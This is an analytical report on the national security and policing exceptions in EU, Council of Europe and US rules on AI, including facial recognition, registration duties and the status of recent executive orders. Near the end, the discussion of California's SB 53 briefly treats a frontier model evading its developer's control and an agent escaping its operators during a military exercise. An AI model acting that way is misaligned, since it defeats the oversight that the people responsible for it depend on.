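The line between national security and public security matters because preventing threats to public security counts as law enforcement. In La Quadrature du Net, the court described national security as "the primary interest in protecting the essential functions of the State" and society's fundamental interests. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, and the court's main example was terrorism. Drawing on later judgments, the Commission's 2025 guidelines add that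 road safety and the administration of justice are not national security.

EU law describes public security in much the same terms as national security. Vogiatzoglou quotes a regulation on data flows under which public security presupposes a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat affecting one of the fundamental interests of society". Examples include threats to essential public services and to the survival of the population. Terrorism can be a matter of either national or public security.

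The court distinguishes threats to national security from threats to public security by their nature, seriousness and specific circumstances. Public security covers the general and permanent risk of serious crime and of disturbances, even serious ones. Prabu and Wisniak report that in the later SpaceNet case, the court allowed a state to order indiscriminate data retention for a limited time only if the threat to national security was "genuine and present or foreseeable" and supported by sufficiently concrete circumstances.

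A judge can apply this test to particular events, but a software developer can't apply it to a product. Suppose police use a tool that searches video for known extremists. In March they have no specific plot in mind, and in April they learn of a planned bombing. Under the court's test, the threat may have moved from public security to national security, even though the code and cameras haven't changed. ECNL similarly argues that developers will not distinguish between a system for investigating a drug gang and one for investigating a bomb threat, and concludes that nobody can define in advance a technology used exclusively for national security.

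That conclusion is too strong for the Act as adopted, because whether it applies can depend on each use after the sale. But the provider of a high-risk system has to comply before supplying it, and so must decide by then what the system is for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a provider that does not consistently exclude high-risk uses as intending them. A company that advertises a tool "for security agencies" would therefore probably be selling a system for two purposes.

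However, clearly labelling a system for national security does not stop customers from using it for other purposes. ECNL gives the example of Pegasus, spyware nominally made for national security that governments allegedly also used for law enforcement, with human rights violations around the world.

### One tool, three users

Suppose a European company builds an image-matching tool for one intelligence service. The service gives the tool a photograph of an unknown person, and the tool searches a database of faces for a match. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, this is remote biometric identification because the tool identifies people by comparing their biometric data with a reference database, without their active involvement. A tool that matched only number plates, clothing logos or picture backgrounds would not qualify.

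As long as the intelligence service uses the tool exclusively for national security, the AI Act, including its prohibitions, does not apply to the service or to the company that supplied the tool for that purpose. The 2025 guidelines give the example of a private operator that runs live facial recognition for an intelligence agency and is also outside the Act.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, exempts national security activities, but it applies when the company collects photographs of identifiable people to develop the tool. Vogiatzoglou argues that EU data protection law also continues to apply to data that private companies or the police originally collected, even after an intelligence service obtains it. The case law supports this most clearly for what the company itself does, such as handing over its customers' photographs. The service's own searches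 fall mainly under national intelligence law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

The service then lends the tool to a counter-terrorism police unit for a weekend. If the unit uses it to investigate a suspected bomber, the Act covers the search, however short the loan. The unit could argue that the court itself gives terrorism as an example of a threat to national security. But terrorist acts are also crimes, and the Commission's position is that the Act applies whenever anyone uses AI to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute crime.

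It is unclear whether the exclusion covers a police unit when national law gives it a purely intelligence task, such as monitoring a foreign network, with no criminal investigation attached. It might, because the draft guidelines consider the function an authority is performing rather than its name, and they note that intelligence and police powers sometimes overlap. The 2025 guidelines make this unlikely, however, because they count any police work against threats to public security as law enforcement.

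For the bomber investigation, the unit must ensure that the tool complies with the AI Act. The Act's prohibitions already apply, with some exceptions for the police, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Law Enforcement Directive, the counterpart of the GDPR for police work, governs the unit's handling of personal data.

Finally, the unit passes the tool to ordinary detectives, who want to identify a burglar from a private security camera. This use can no longer plausibly be described as national security. The draft guidelines list almost exactly this use as high-risk, and the Law Enforcement Directive applies to the data. If the company also starts selling the tool to police forces, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The intelligence service can keep using the tool without a deployer's duties.

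The Act formally covers the tool as soon as it enters police work, but this change of use is hard to detect. The service did not have to register the tool, so the national regulators who enforce the Act may not know that it exists, and they depend on the borrower to recognise its new duties. This leakage from an exempt context triggers legal duties, but outsiders have little means of checking whether they are met.

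The AI Act seems even less likely to apply if the intelligence service keeps the tool and shares only its output with the police. Suppose the service runs a search for its own purposes, finds a name and later passes the name to the police. Recital 24 brings a system under the Act when someone uses the system for another purpose, but the police have received only its output. They do not appear to be deployers, and the service did not use the tool for law enforcement. A false match could still lead to an arrest. Data protection law and criminal procedure limit what the police may do with the name, but no duty under the AI Act seems to require that anyone tested the tool. The Act would cover the search if the service ran it on behalf of the police as part of a criminal investigation, because the service would then be performing a law enforcement function.

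The Act's ban on untargeted scraping of facial images may leave a similar gap. It would not apply to an intelligence service that used such scraping to build a database exclusively for national security. As worded, the ban also would not stop the police from searching the finished database, though data protection law might.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024. Under Article 3(2), a state that has joined the convention is "not required" to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, but may choose to do so. The AI Act, by contrast, automatically excludes such activities from its scope.

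The convention also requires exempt activities to be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and to respect the state's democratic institutions and processes. Article 2(3) of the AI Act has no such condition. The condition adds little to states' existing obligations. As Vogiatzoglou points out, the European Convention on Human Rights binds every EU member and has no general exclusion for national security. Someone wrongly placed under surveillance by an intelligence service could rely on the European Convention even if neither AI instrument applied.

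A December 2023 draft of the AI convention exempted only the protection of "essential" national security interests, according to Constantino and van der Linden. The final text dropped the word "essential". It also excludes national defence entirely, without the human rights condition. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is excluded too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

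### Guidance and cases so far

As of December 2026, the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on Article 2(3). The main official interpretation is the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025. According to the summary in eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, they call for a narrow interpretation of the exclusions. The Commission published draft high-risk guidelines in May 2026. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

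National practice is hard to observe because much of it is secret. Prabu and Wisniak report that France has allowed algorithmic analysis of communications metadata for counter-terrorism since 2015, and that a 2024 law extended the technique experimentally to foreign interference. Article 2(3) leaves national intelligence powers of this kind to the member states. Hungary, by contrast, had not invoked the exclusion for its use of facial recognition on protesters as of February 2026.

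A Spanish dispute over access to information is the closest thing to a test of a government's national security claim. In 2018 the campaign group Civio asked for the source code of BOSCO, a system that determines who receives help with electricity bills. The government refused, partly on national security grounds. Spain's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025 and ordered the government to give access. A government can therefore invoke national security even for a welfare program, and a court can overrule it, but this took seven years even though Civio knew from the start that the system existed.

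## Police and border exceptions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to police and border authorities that use AI, but not to an intelligence service working exclusively on national security. The exceptions for police and border authorities remove some duties for them and their suppliers, delay others, and keep some of the resulting records from the public. Each exception has its own conditions, and most leave a court or regulator some power to intervene.

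### Live facial recognition

Article 5 bans "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement, for example when cameras in a railway station compare every passing face with a watchlist. The ban covers only the use of such systems, so a company may still sell them. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), police may use them where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

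- searching for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine and present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in an offence listed in Annex II that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

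Annex II includes murder, rape, armed robbery, drug trafficking and environmental crime, but not ordinary theft. Recital 33 says the four-year threshold is meant to ensure that the offence is serious enough. Because national law sets the sentences, the same offence can qualify in one member state but not in another.

Even for these purposes, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. They need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, which must limit the period, the area and the people covered. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system. After using it, they must notify the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for the Act) and the data protection authority. Nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's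 output.

In an urgent case, such as a search for a kidnapped child, police can switch on the cameras before they have authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Police can also delay registration in an emergency, but the text has no similar exception for the rights assessment.

Police can rely on these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. The law may cover all the listed purposes or only some of them. The July 2026 amendments did not change this.

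The ban also has geographical limits. Recital 19 excludes border control areas from "publicly accessible" spaces, so the ban does not cover live face scanning at a passport desk. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the bans on certain police uses have a separate legal basis, the data protection article of the EU treaties. Under Recitals 40 and 41, these bans therefore do not bind Denmark and bind Ireland only in part.

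### Recorded footage

The ban does not cover police who save the station's footage and search it the next day. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) calls the distinction between live and retrospective identification important to the Act. The definition of "real-time" includes short delays to prevent circumvention, but it does not specify a limit in minutes.

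The Act classifies retrospective identification as high-risk instead of banning it. Under Article 26(10), police who search recordings for a particular suspect need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, which they can request up to 48 hours after the search. They don't need authorisation to initially identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. The article prohibits untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person, but it doesn't limit searches to a list of serious offences. Like the other high-risk duties, these rules don't apply until December 2027.

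Police could get around this boundary by relabelling live face searches as delayed ones, since both can use the same cameras, software and face database. Delay prevents police from using a search to stop someone on the spot, but it does little for a demonstrator who fears being fined by post.

The rule for police identity checks is less strict. According to *Recital 33*, officers may use biometric identification without prior authorisation under the Act if someone refuses to give a name, or can't because of an accident or illness.

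### Bans that stop short of the police

The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and educational institutions, so a border guard may use software intended to detect nervousness in a traveller's face. The Act does, however, class emotion recognition as high-risk.

The ban on biometric categorisation forbids systems that use a person's body or face to infer race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. It does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Sorting images by hair colour to find a suspect seems safely within that wording. It is much less clear whether police may infer religion from a face. eucrim's summary of the Commission's guidelines treats categorisation by sensitive traits as prohibited unless EU law demonstrably justifies it, which supports a narrow reading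 of the law enforcement exception.

The ban on predicting crime applies to the police, but only when a system assesses a person's risk of offending "based solely" on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. The ban doesn't normally cover a tool that predicts burglaries by street, because it doesn't assess a person.

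### Lighter duties for police and border systems

For high-risk systems that the Act permits, these are the main differences:

| Duty | Usual rule | Police and border exception |
|---|---|---|
| Registration (Article 49) | Entry in a public EU database | Shorter entry in a non-public section |
| Conformity assessment (Article 46) | Complete before use, unless a regulator authorises otherwise | In an emergency, police can start first and seek authorisation during or after use |
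| Disclosure (Article 50) | Tell people about chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition | No disclosure for certain uses that the law permits against crime |
| Checking biometric matches (Article 14) | Two people verify each match before anyone acts on it | National or EU law can waive the second check as disproportionate |
| Transition for large EU databases (Article 111) | Annex III duties start in December 2027 | AI components in place before August 2027 have until the end of 2030 |

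The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 changed none of these exceptions, although it shortened one of the registration forms.

Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, only the Commission and the designated national authorities can open the non-public section of the database. *Annex II*, from the European civil liberties monitor Statewatch, marks the details that police and border systems may leave out. Providers need not describe a system's input data and operating logic or upload its instructions for use, and police forces need not submit the summary of their rights assessment. The public therefore can't use the database to learn that a force has bought a particular tool, and regulators who can look it up get less information than the public gets about a hiring tool.

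The emergency rule in Article 46 resembles the one for live facial recognition but sets no deadline in hours. It applies only when urgency is duly justified, either by exceptional reasons of public security or by a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety. The police force must request authorisation "without undue delay". If the regulator refuses, the force must stop using the system and discard the results, though it may already have made an arrest by then.

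The disclosure exceptions are mainly for covert work. An officer could use a chatbot posing as a teenager to catch someone seeking to abuse children. A chatbot that the public uses to report crimes must still identify itself as a machine.

The large databases include the Schengen Information System, which circulates alerts on people and objects, and the systems that record visas, asylum seekers' fingerprints and travellers' entries and exits. The longest delay covers only AI that was already in these databases before August 2027. Other older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, and a new police system first supplied in 2028 gets no grace period. Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* therefore overstates the rule when it says the authorities have a "total exemption" for high-risk systems until at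 least 2031.

Statewatch also objects that the Act gives no protection to the millions of people who apply for visas from abroad. This is partly right. The Act applies to affected persons located in the EU, so a visa applicant in Lagos may be unable to demand an explanation of a decision. But a European authority's duty to use a properly tested system doesn't depend on where the applicant lives.

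### The Article 6(3) filter

A provider can avoid the high-risk duties altogether by concluding that its system, although on the Annex III list, poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. This filter is open to companies in every listed field, but it matters particularly in policing, where so much of the work is preparing files for somebody else's decision. The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

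- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate crime reports.
- It improves the result of a completed human activity, such as the wording of an officer's finished report.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. It might flag a detective whose decisions to close cases differ from everyone else's.
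- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating a witness statement.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the filter's conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as reliability, behaviour or movements. Software that ranks suspects by how likely they are to reoffend is therefore high-risk, even if its maker describes the ranking as preparation for a detective's decision.

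The provider must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and give the documentation to the regulator on request. The Commission had proposed dropping the duty to register the system, but legislators kept it. Recital 22 of the amending regulation describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". However, legislators deleted two items from the registration form: the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of member states where the system is available. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, lists weaker transparency as one of the amendments' faults.

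For most systems, the public can see which condition a provider relied on to pass the filter. Providers of police and border systems don't have to register that condition, and their entries are not public. These entries contain little more than the provider's details and the system's name, purpose and status, so a regulator who wants to know why a tool passed the filter has to ask for the assessment.

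The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would make the filter harder to use for systems built from several parts. Enzai, a compliance software company, quotes the rule that "the combined configuration is treated as a single AI system" for classification. The rule also covers agentic systems, whose components coordinate and act through linked steps, if the components together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

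Suppose an AI assistant for police has one module that transcribes interviews, another that translates them and a third that judges which witnesses are reliable. The transcription module would probably pass the filter on its own, but not as part of this assistant, because the whole system influences how police evaluate evidence. Having an officer make the final decision would not change the classification. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft, human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems and not a reason to exclude a system from that category.

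The draft is less helpful when a force buys the three modules separately and connects them itself. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, explains that classification depends on intended purpose, and perhaps none of the three sellers intended the combination. The force might then become the provider under Article 25. Once the high-risk duties start in December 2027, the original provider will have to give such a new provider technical documentation and access. A seller can avoid this duty by stating clearly in its documentation that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

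The guidelines are not binding, but EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) expects them to shape how national regulators interpret Article 6 from 2027.

### How governments won the exceptions

In June 2023 the European Parliament supported a full ban on live biometric surveillance. It gave up that position in the December 2023 deal, after three days of negotiation, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*. Governments had pushed for allowances for law enforcement, including predictive policing. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reports that Parliament considered accepting limited live identification in exchange for concessions elsewhere.

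Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* attributes several of the exemptions partly to secret lobbying by France and other states. Its journalists analysed more than 100 documents, including records from the committee of national ambassadors that prepares Council meetings. According to Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*, France and others wanted all police, immigration and border authorities to be free to use emotion recognition. Police also obtained an exemption for biometric categorisation. Greece was among the states that demanded exclusions.

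The final text on emotion recognition fits this account well. Parliament wanted the ban to cover policing and borders as well as work and education, but governments limited it to work and education. The lobbying explains less about live facial recognition, where governments were defending an exception already in the Commission's 2021 proposal. That exception let police use the technology to find missing children, prevent imminent attacks and locate suspects in serious crimes.

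The investigation also warned that police could use biometric surveillance on climate protests by citing national security. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's later guidelines, which treat police work against threats to public security as law enforcement. But a police force that relied on it anyway would have no duty to register the system, so years might pass before anyone challenged it.

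### The case for the exceptions

The case for police exceptions is strongest in covert and urgent work. A public register showing which force uses which tool, and how it works, could help a fugitive avoid detection. A conformity assessment can take months, which is too long for a kidnapping that may be over in hours. Without facial recognition, officers may have to search hundreds of hours of video for the victim, and tired people, like the software, miss faces and misidentify strangers. The filter has a similar justification, since a force gains little from a full compliance file for software that finds duplicate reports.

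These arguments fit border and asylum work less well. People who apply for a visa know that an authority is examining them, and publishing the name and general purpose of a document-checking tool would reveal little that they could exploit. They could exploit details of how the tool detects forgeries, but the Act could have withheld only those details. Instead, its non-public section applies the same rules to routine visa processing as to undercover operations.

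Police and border systems that remain high-risk must meet the Act's other high-risk requirements once those take effect. Member states must assign supervision of these systems to their data protection authority or to a body with equivalent independence. If a police force develops its own system, the technical documentation stays on the force's premises, but supervisors with security clearance can demand immediate access. The supervisor is therefore the main check on tools that the public can't see, and how well this works depends on whether it has enough staff and is willing to demand access.

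The July 2026 amendments made the Act rely more on that supervisor. They gave the AI Office new powers over certain systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, except those provided by police and border authorities. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, now request documents under the Act through the supervisor, but they keep any power under other laws to go directly to the police.

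### Hungary's Pride law

In 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed the authorities to ban Pride events under a 2021 "child protection" law, and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attendees could be fined up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Prabu and Wisniak write that the change enabled real-time identification in public places and may have directly breached Article 5.

If the identification was live, the Act's exceptions would not have permitted it. Attending a banned march is not among the offences in Annex II, and its penalty, a fine, is far below the threshold of four years in prison. Hungary would have a better defence if police photographed the crowd and ran the pictures through a database later. The ban would then not apply, and neither would the authorisation rule for retrospective searches, which had not yet taken effect. The EU's Charter of Fundamental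 Rights and the data protection rules for police would still have protected the march, but the AI Act would have added almost no protection.

ECNL, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union urged the European Commission to open infringement proceedings under the Act and the Charter. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have opened a case under the AI Act. In 2022, before the facial recognition rules existed, it took Hungary to the Court of Justice over the 2021 law.

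Hungarian voters then elected a new government under Péter Magyar, which took office in May 2026. On 13 October, parliament approved a bill to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the 2021 law (Lavers, 2026, *Hungarian lawmakers approve bill to remove anti-LGBTQ provisions from ‘child protection’ law*). According to Arcuri's *Hungary scraps Viktor Orban’s anti-LGBTQ+ laws* (2026), those provisions had served to outlaw Pride events. A month before the vote, Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) had called the reforms an important but incomplete step. Removing the grounds for banning Pride does not in itself end the police's power to use facial recognition for minor offences, and it is unclear whether that power survives.

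## National security carve-outs in US executive orders and guidance

American rules on AI also treat national security separately, but presidents wrote most of them and have withdrawn major ones twice since 2023. The first withdrawal, in January 2025, ended a reporting duty that applied to companies regardless of their models' purpose. The second, in June 2026, ended the main published rules for AI in military and intelligence systems.

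### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October. It directed the Commerce Department to require information from companies developing the most capable models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

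A company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them and how the model performed in red-team tests. The duty applied once the company was training a model or planning to, whether it meant to sell the model to hospitals, to the Air Force or not at all. The reporting section had no exemption for defence work, research or internal use. It covered only companies, so an agency that trained its own model apparently had nothing to report.

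The order did treat the government's own use of AI differently depending on context. It directed the Office of Management and Budget to write rules for agencies, but section 4.8 left national security systems, and military and intelligence uses, to a separate memorandum.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. Commerce had proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not made it final, so the reporting system was never fully running. The revocation did not repeal the Defense Production Act, and a future president could try the same approach again. The reporting requirement, which applied regardless of context of use, was therefore the first to end, while the agency rules and the security memorandum, by then separate documents, remained in place.

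Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on frontier models, pursues some of the same aims through voluntary cooperation. It provides for 30 days of early access to a model before public release and forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance. An earlier outline proposed 90 days, according to Defense One (2026). Because the access period is tied to public release, a company that keeps a model for internal use may never be asked for access. The 2023 duty would have applied to that model during training.

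### What counts as a national security system

The budget office's rules stop where a "national security system" begins. Congress defined the term in a statute on federal information security (44 U.S.C. 3552), long before anyone applied it to language models. It means an information system that an agency, or a contractor or other organisation acting for it, uses or operates, and that meets at least one of these tests:

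- Its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities, cryptologic activities related to national security, or command and control of military forces.
- It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon.
- It is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions. Routine administrative systems, such as payroll and logistics, do not count under this test.
- Procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

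The Defense Department's chatbot for questions about pay would normally meet none of the four tests for a national security system, so the civilian rules apply to it. A program that plans canteen menus on a permanently classified network would meet the last test, which applies regardless of what the software does. Each agency decides whether its own systems qualify, with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

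The statute's test is whether a system's use "involves" intelligence activities, which is much looser than the "exclusively" in the EU's AI Act. For example, the FBI, which is both a police force and part of the intelligence community, might use one face-matching system to identify both spies and bank robbers. The AI Act would cover the bank robbery searches on a comparable European system. Under the American definition, the whole system could qualify, because intelligence need not be its main use.

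The Office of Management and Budget's rules limit this carve-out somewhat, because they exclude AI only when an agency uses it as a component of a national security system. If an agency ran a separate copy of an AI tool only for robbery cases, that copy would still come under the civilian rules. An agency that wants to avoid those rules therefore has a reason to keep everything on one system.

### The civilian rules

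In March 2024, Shalanda Young, the budget director under Biden, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum known as M-24-10. It required agencies to follow minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. The Office of Management and Budget replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025.

The new memorandum merges the two categories into "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. It keeps most of the practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the requirements.

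The guidance contains several exemptions besides the exclusion for national security systems. M-24-10 exempted agencies from the minimum practices when they were only evaluating a product they might buy. M-25-21 exempts pilot projects that are limited in scale and duration and that the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks. The pilot exemption makes sense for testing a tool on a few dozen volunteers, but a pilot that helps decide real benefit claims can harm each claimant as much as the finished system, though it affects fewer of them.

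The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground could cover many situations. However, the officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons.

Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list theirs individually. So the Pentagon's pay chatbot must follow the civilian rules, but it does not appear in the inventory that outsiders can use to check whether an agency complies.

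National security carve-outs also appear outside safety rules. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 required the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and directed the Office of Management and Budget to make exceptions, as appropriate, for national security systems.

### The 2024 security framework

On 24 October 2024, the White House issued the memorandum that Executive Order 14110 had called for, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The memorandum was later numbered NSM-25. The White House released it with the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which DataGuidance describes as the security counterpart to M-24-10.

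The framework started with a list of prohibited uses, something the civilian memorandum didn't have. Among other things, agencies could not use AI to:

- track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, such as free speech;
- infer someone's religion, race or political identity from biometric data alone;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

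Some of these bans were weaker than they looked. The ban on tracking people "based solely" on protected activity did not cover an agency that tracked a protester partly for her speeches and partly for her foreign contacts. Another item forbade AI that "unlawfully" disadvantages people because of race or religion, which was already illegal. The rules on immigration and nuclear weapons were more useful, because an official could tell whether a given system broke them.

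The tier below the bans covered high-impact uses, such as identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for a military or police operation, or classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Agencies could use AI for these if they assessed the risks, tested the system under realistic conditions, trained its operators and kept a human responsible. Chief AI officers could waive these minimum practices on grounds much like the civilian ones, or if following them could damage national security.

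One weakness of the framework, shared with the civilian rules, was that the officer who granted a waiver worked for the agency that wanted it. But the standard was at least public, so a member of Congress could cite it against an agency.

### What stands in December 2026

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. One sentence rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That sentence doesn't name the 2024 framework, but the phrase very likely refers mainly to it. The table shows the resulting position.

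| Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked, January 2025 |
| M-24-10 | Replaced, April 2025 |
| M-25-21 | Apparently in force; NSPM-11 treated it as current |
| NSM-25 | Rescinded, June 2026 |
| 2024 security framework | Almost certainly rescinded with NSM-25 |
| NSPM-11 | In force |
| New AI policy for national security systems | Due 3 September 2026; no public text apparent |
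| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Update due 3 September 2026; the 2023 version appears to be the latest public one |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, but voluntary for companies |

The memorandum says earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and made agencies dependent on single suppliers. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". The complaint about bureaucracy has some basis. An analyst who wants to summarise intercepted messages with a new model gains little from a months-long review designed for systems that select targets.

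The old rules ended the day the memorandum was signed. It gave the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, the interagency body that sets security standards for national security systems, 90 days to write a replacement. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the president re-established the committee the same month and made the director of the National Security Agency the national manager for these systems. The head of a large intelligence agency thus has a leading part in setting standards for systems his own agency uses.

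The new policy has to include reporting requirements and should be as consistent as possible with M-25-21 and similar rules, "to the extent appropriate". A classified annex was due at the same time. Without a public text, outsiders can't tell whether the agencies are keeping new rules secret or have missed the deadline.

In practice the gap may be smaller. Agencies must revise their internal policies only after the new guidance comes out, which suggests that the policies they wrote to implement the 2024 framework stay in use until then. But "associated guidance" is vague enough that an agency could consider those policies rescinded.

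NSPM-11 requires AI in the national security agencies to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Standard testing methods were due in early October, to be published "where appropriate". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* objects that agencies get little information on how to protect constitutional rights in practice. This is a fair criticism of the public text, because a ban on unlawful surveillance does not settle how accurate a model must be before an agency relies on it to put someone under lawful surveillance.

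The only waiver in NSPM-11 concerns suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but an agency can keep such a contract for up to a year if national security requires it. One of these policies is that no company should be able to block or disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

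### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had its own rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, independent of either president's AI memorandum. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires that such weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many also need approval from a panel of senior officials before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the panel's review if there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

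The directive also exempts autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it does not cover software that attacks a power grid by itself, although a drone that bombs the same grid may need both approvals. Unarmed platforms are exempt as well. This makes it hard to classify a model that picks targets for human pilots, because the model may shape a strike more than anything in the aircraft does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

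NSPM-11 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, which CSIS notes is its first fixed revision cycle. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a quick rewrite might shorten testing or limit commanders' judgment. Yearly reviews could equally tighten the rules as systems become more capable. No updated directive appears to have been published, so the order's effect on the rules is unclear.

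The Pentagon keeps adding narrower rules. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026.

### Federal activity in state law

California's SB 53 has a carve-out for the federal government in its definition of "catastrophic risk", a term on which much of the law depends. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government".

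A company that sells its model to the Army is still subject to California's law and must publish a safety framework. But its risk assessment can leave out the possibility that the Army, acting lawfully, uses the model to kill more than fifty people. California had little choice, because states have little power over federal agencies.

The word "lawful" keeps the clause from covering everything that happens on a government computer. If a foreign spy steals the weights from a military network and uses them to build a weapon, the risk comes from the spy's actions, so the company should still assess it. The case is harder if an agent escapes its operators' control during a lawful military exercise. The company could argue that the risk arises from federal activity, and a California prosecutor could answer that the escape was not part of that activity. The prosecutor's reading seems better, because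 loss of control is one of the three dangers the law names, but no court appears to have considered the point.

An unlawful federal strike would also fall outside the clause. But a company assessing risks in advance is unlikely to tell California that it expects the federal government, its largest customer, to break the law. SB 53 also lets companies redact published documents to protect national security, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as national security allows.

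New York and Illinois probably have an equivalent clause, since METR did not list it among the main differences between the three laws. New York's legislature originally passed a bill about "critical harm" that had no exclusion for federal activity, but the state later rewrote it along the lines of California's law. METR's comparison does not show whether either state used the same wording as California.

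### A void or a parallel regime

Between October 2024 and June 2026, the security agencies had their own bans, high-impact categories and minimum practices, and their framework went further than the civilian memorandum in its outright bans. The Constitution, surveillance statutes and the laws of war also applied, and still do. Critics sometimes say the security carve-outs leave a legal void, but that was wrong for this period, at least on paper.

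The reply is weaker now because there is no longer a current public document setting out the tests a high-impact model must pass at an intelligence agency. The remaining public sources are general principles, a weapons directive of uncertain status, and laws that mostly predate modern AI. Surveillance law, for example, sets far more precise limits on what an agency may collect than on how wrong a model may be about that material.

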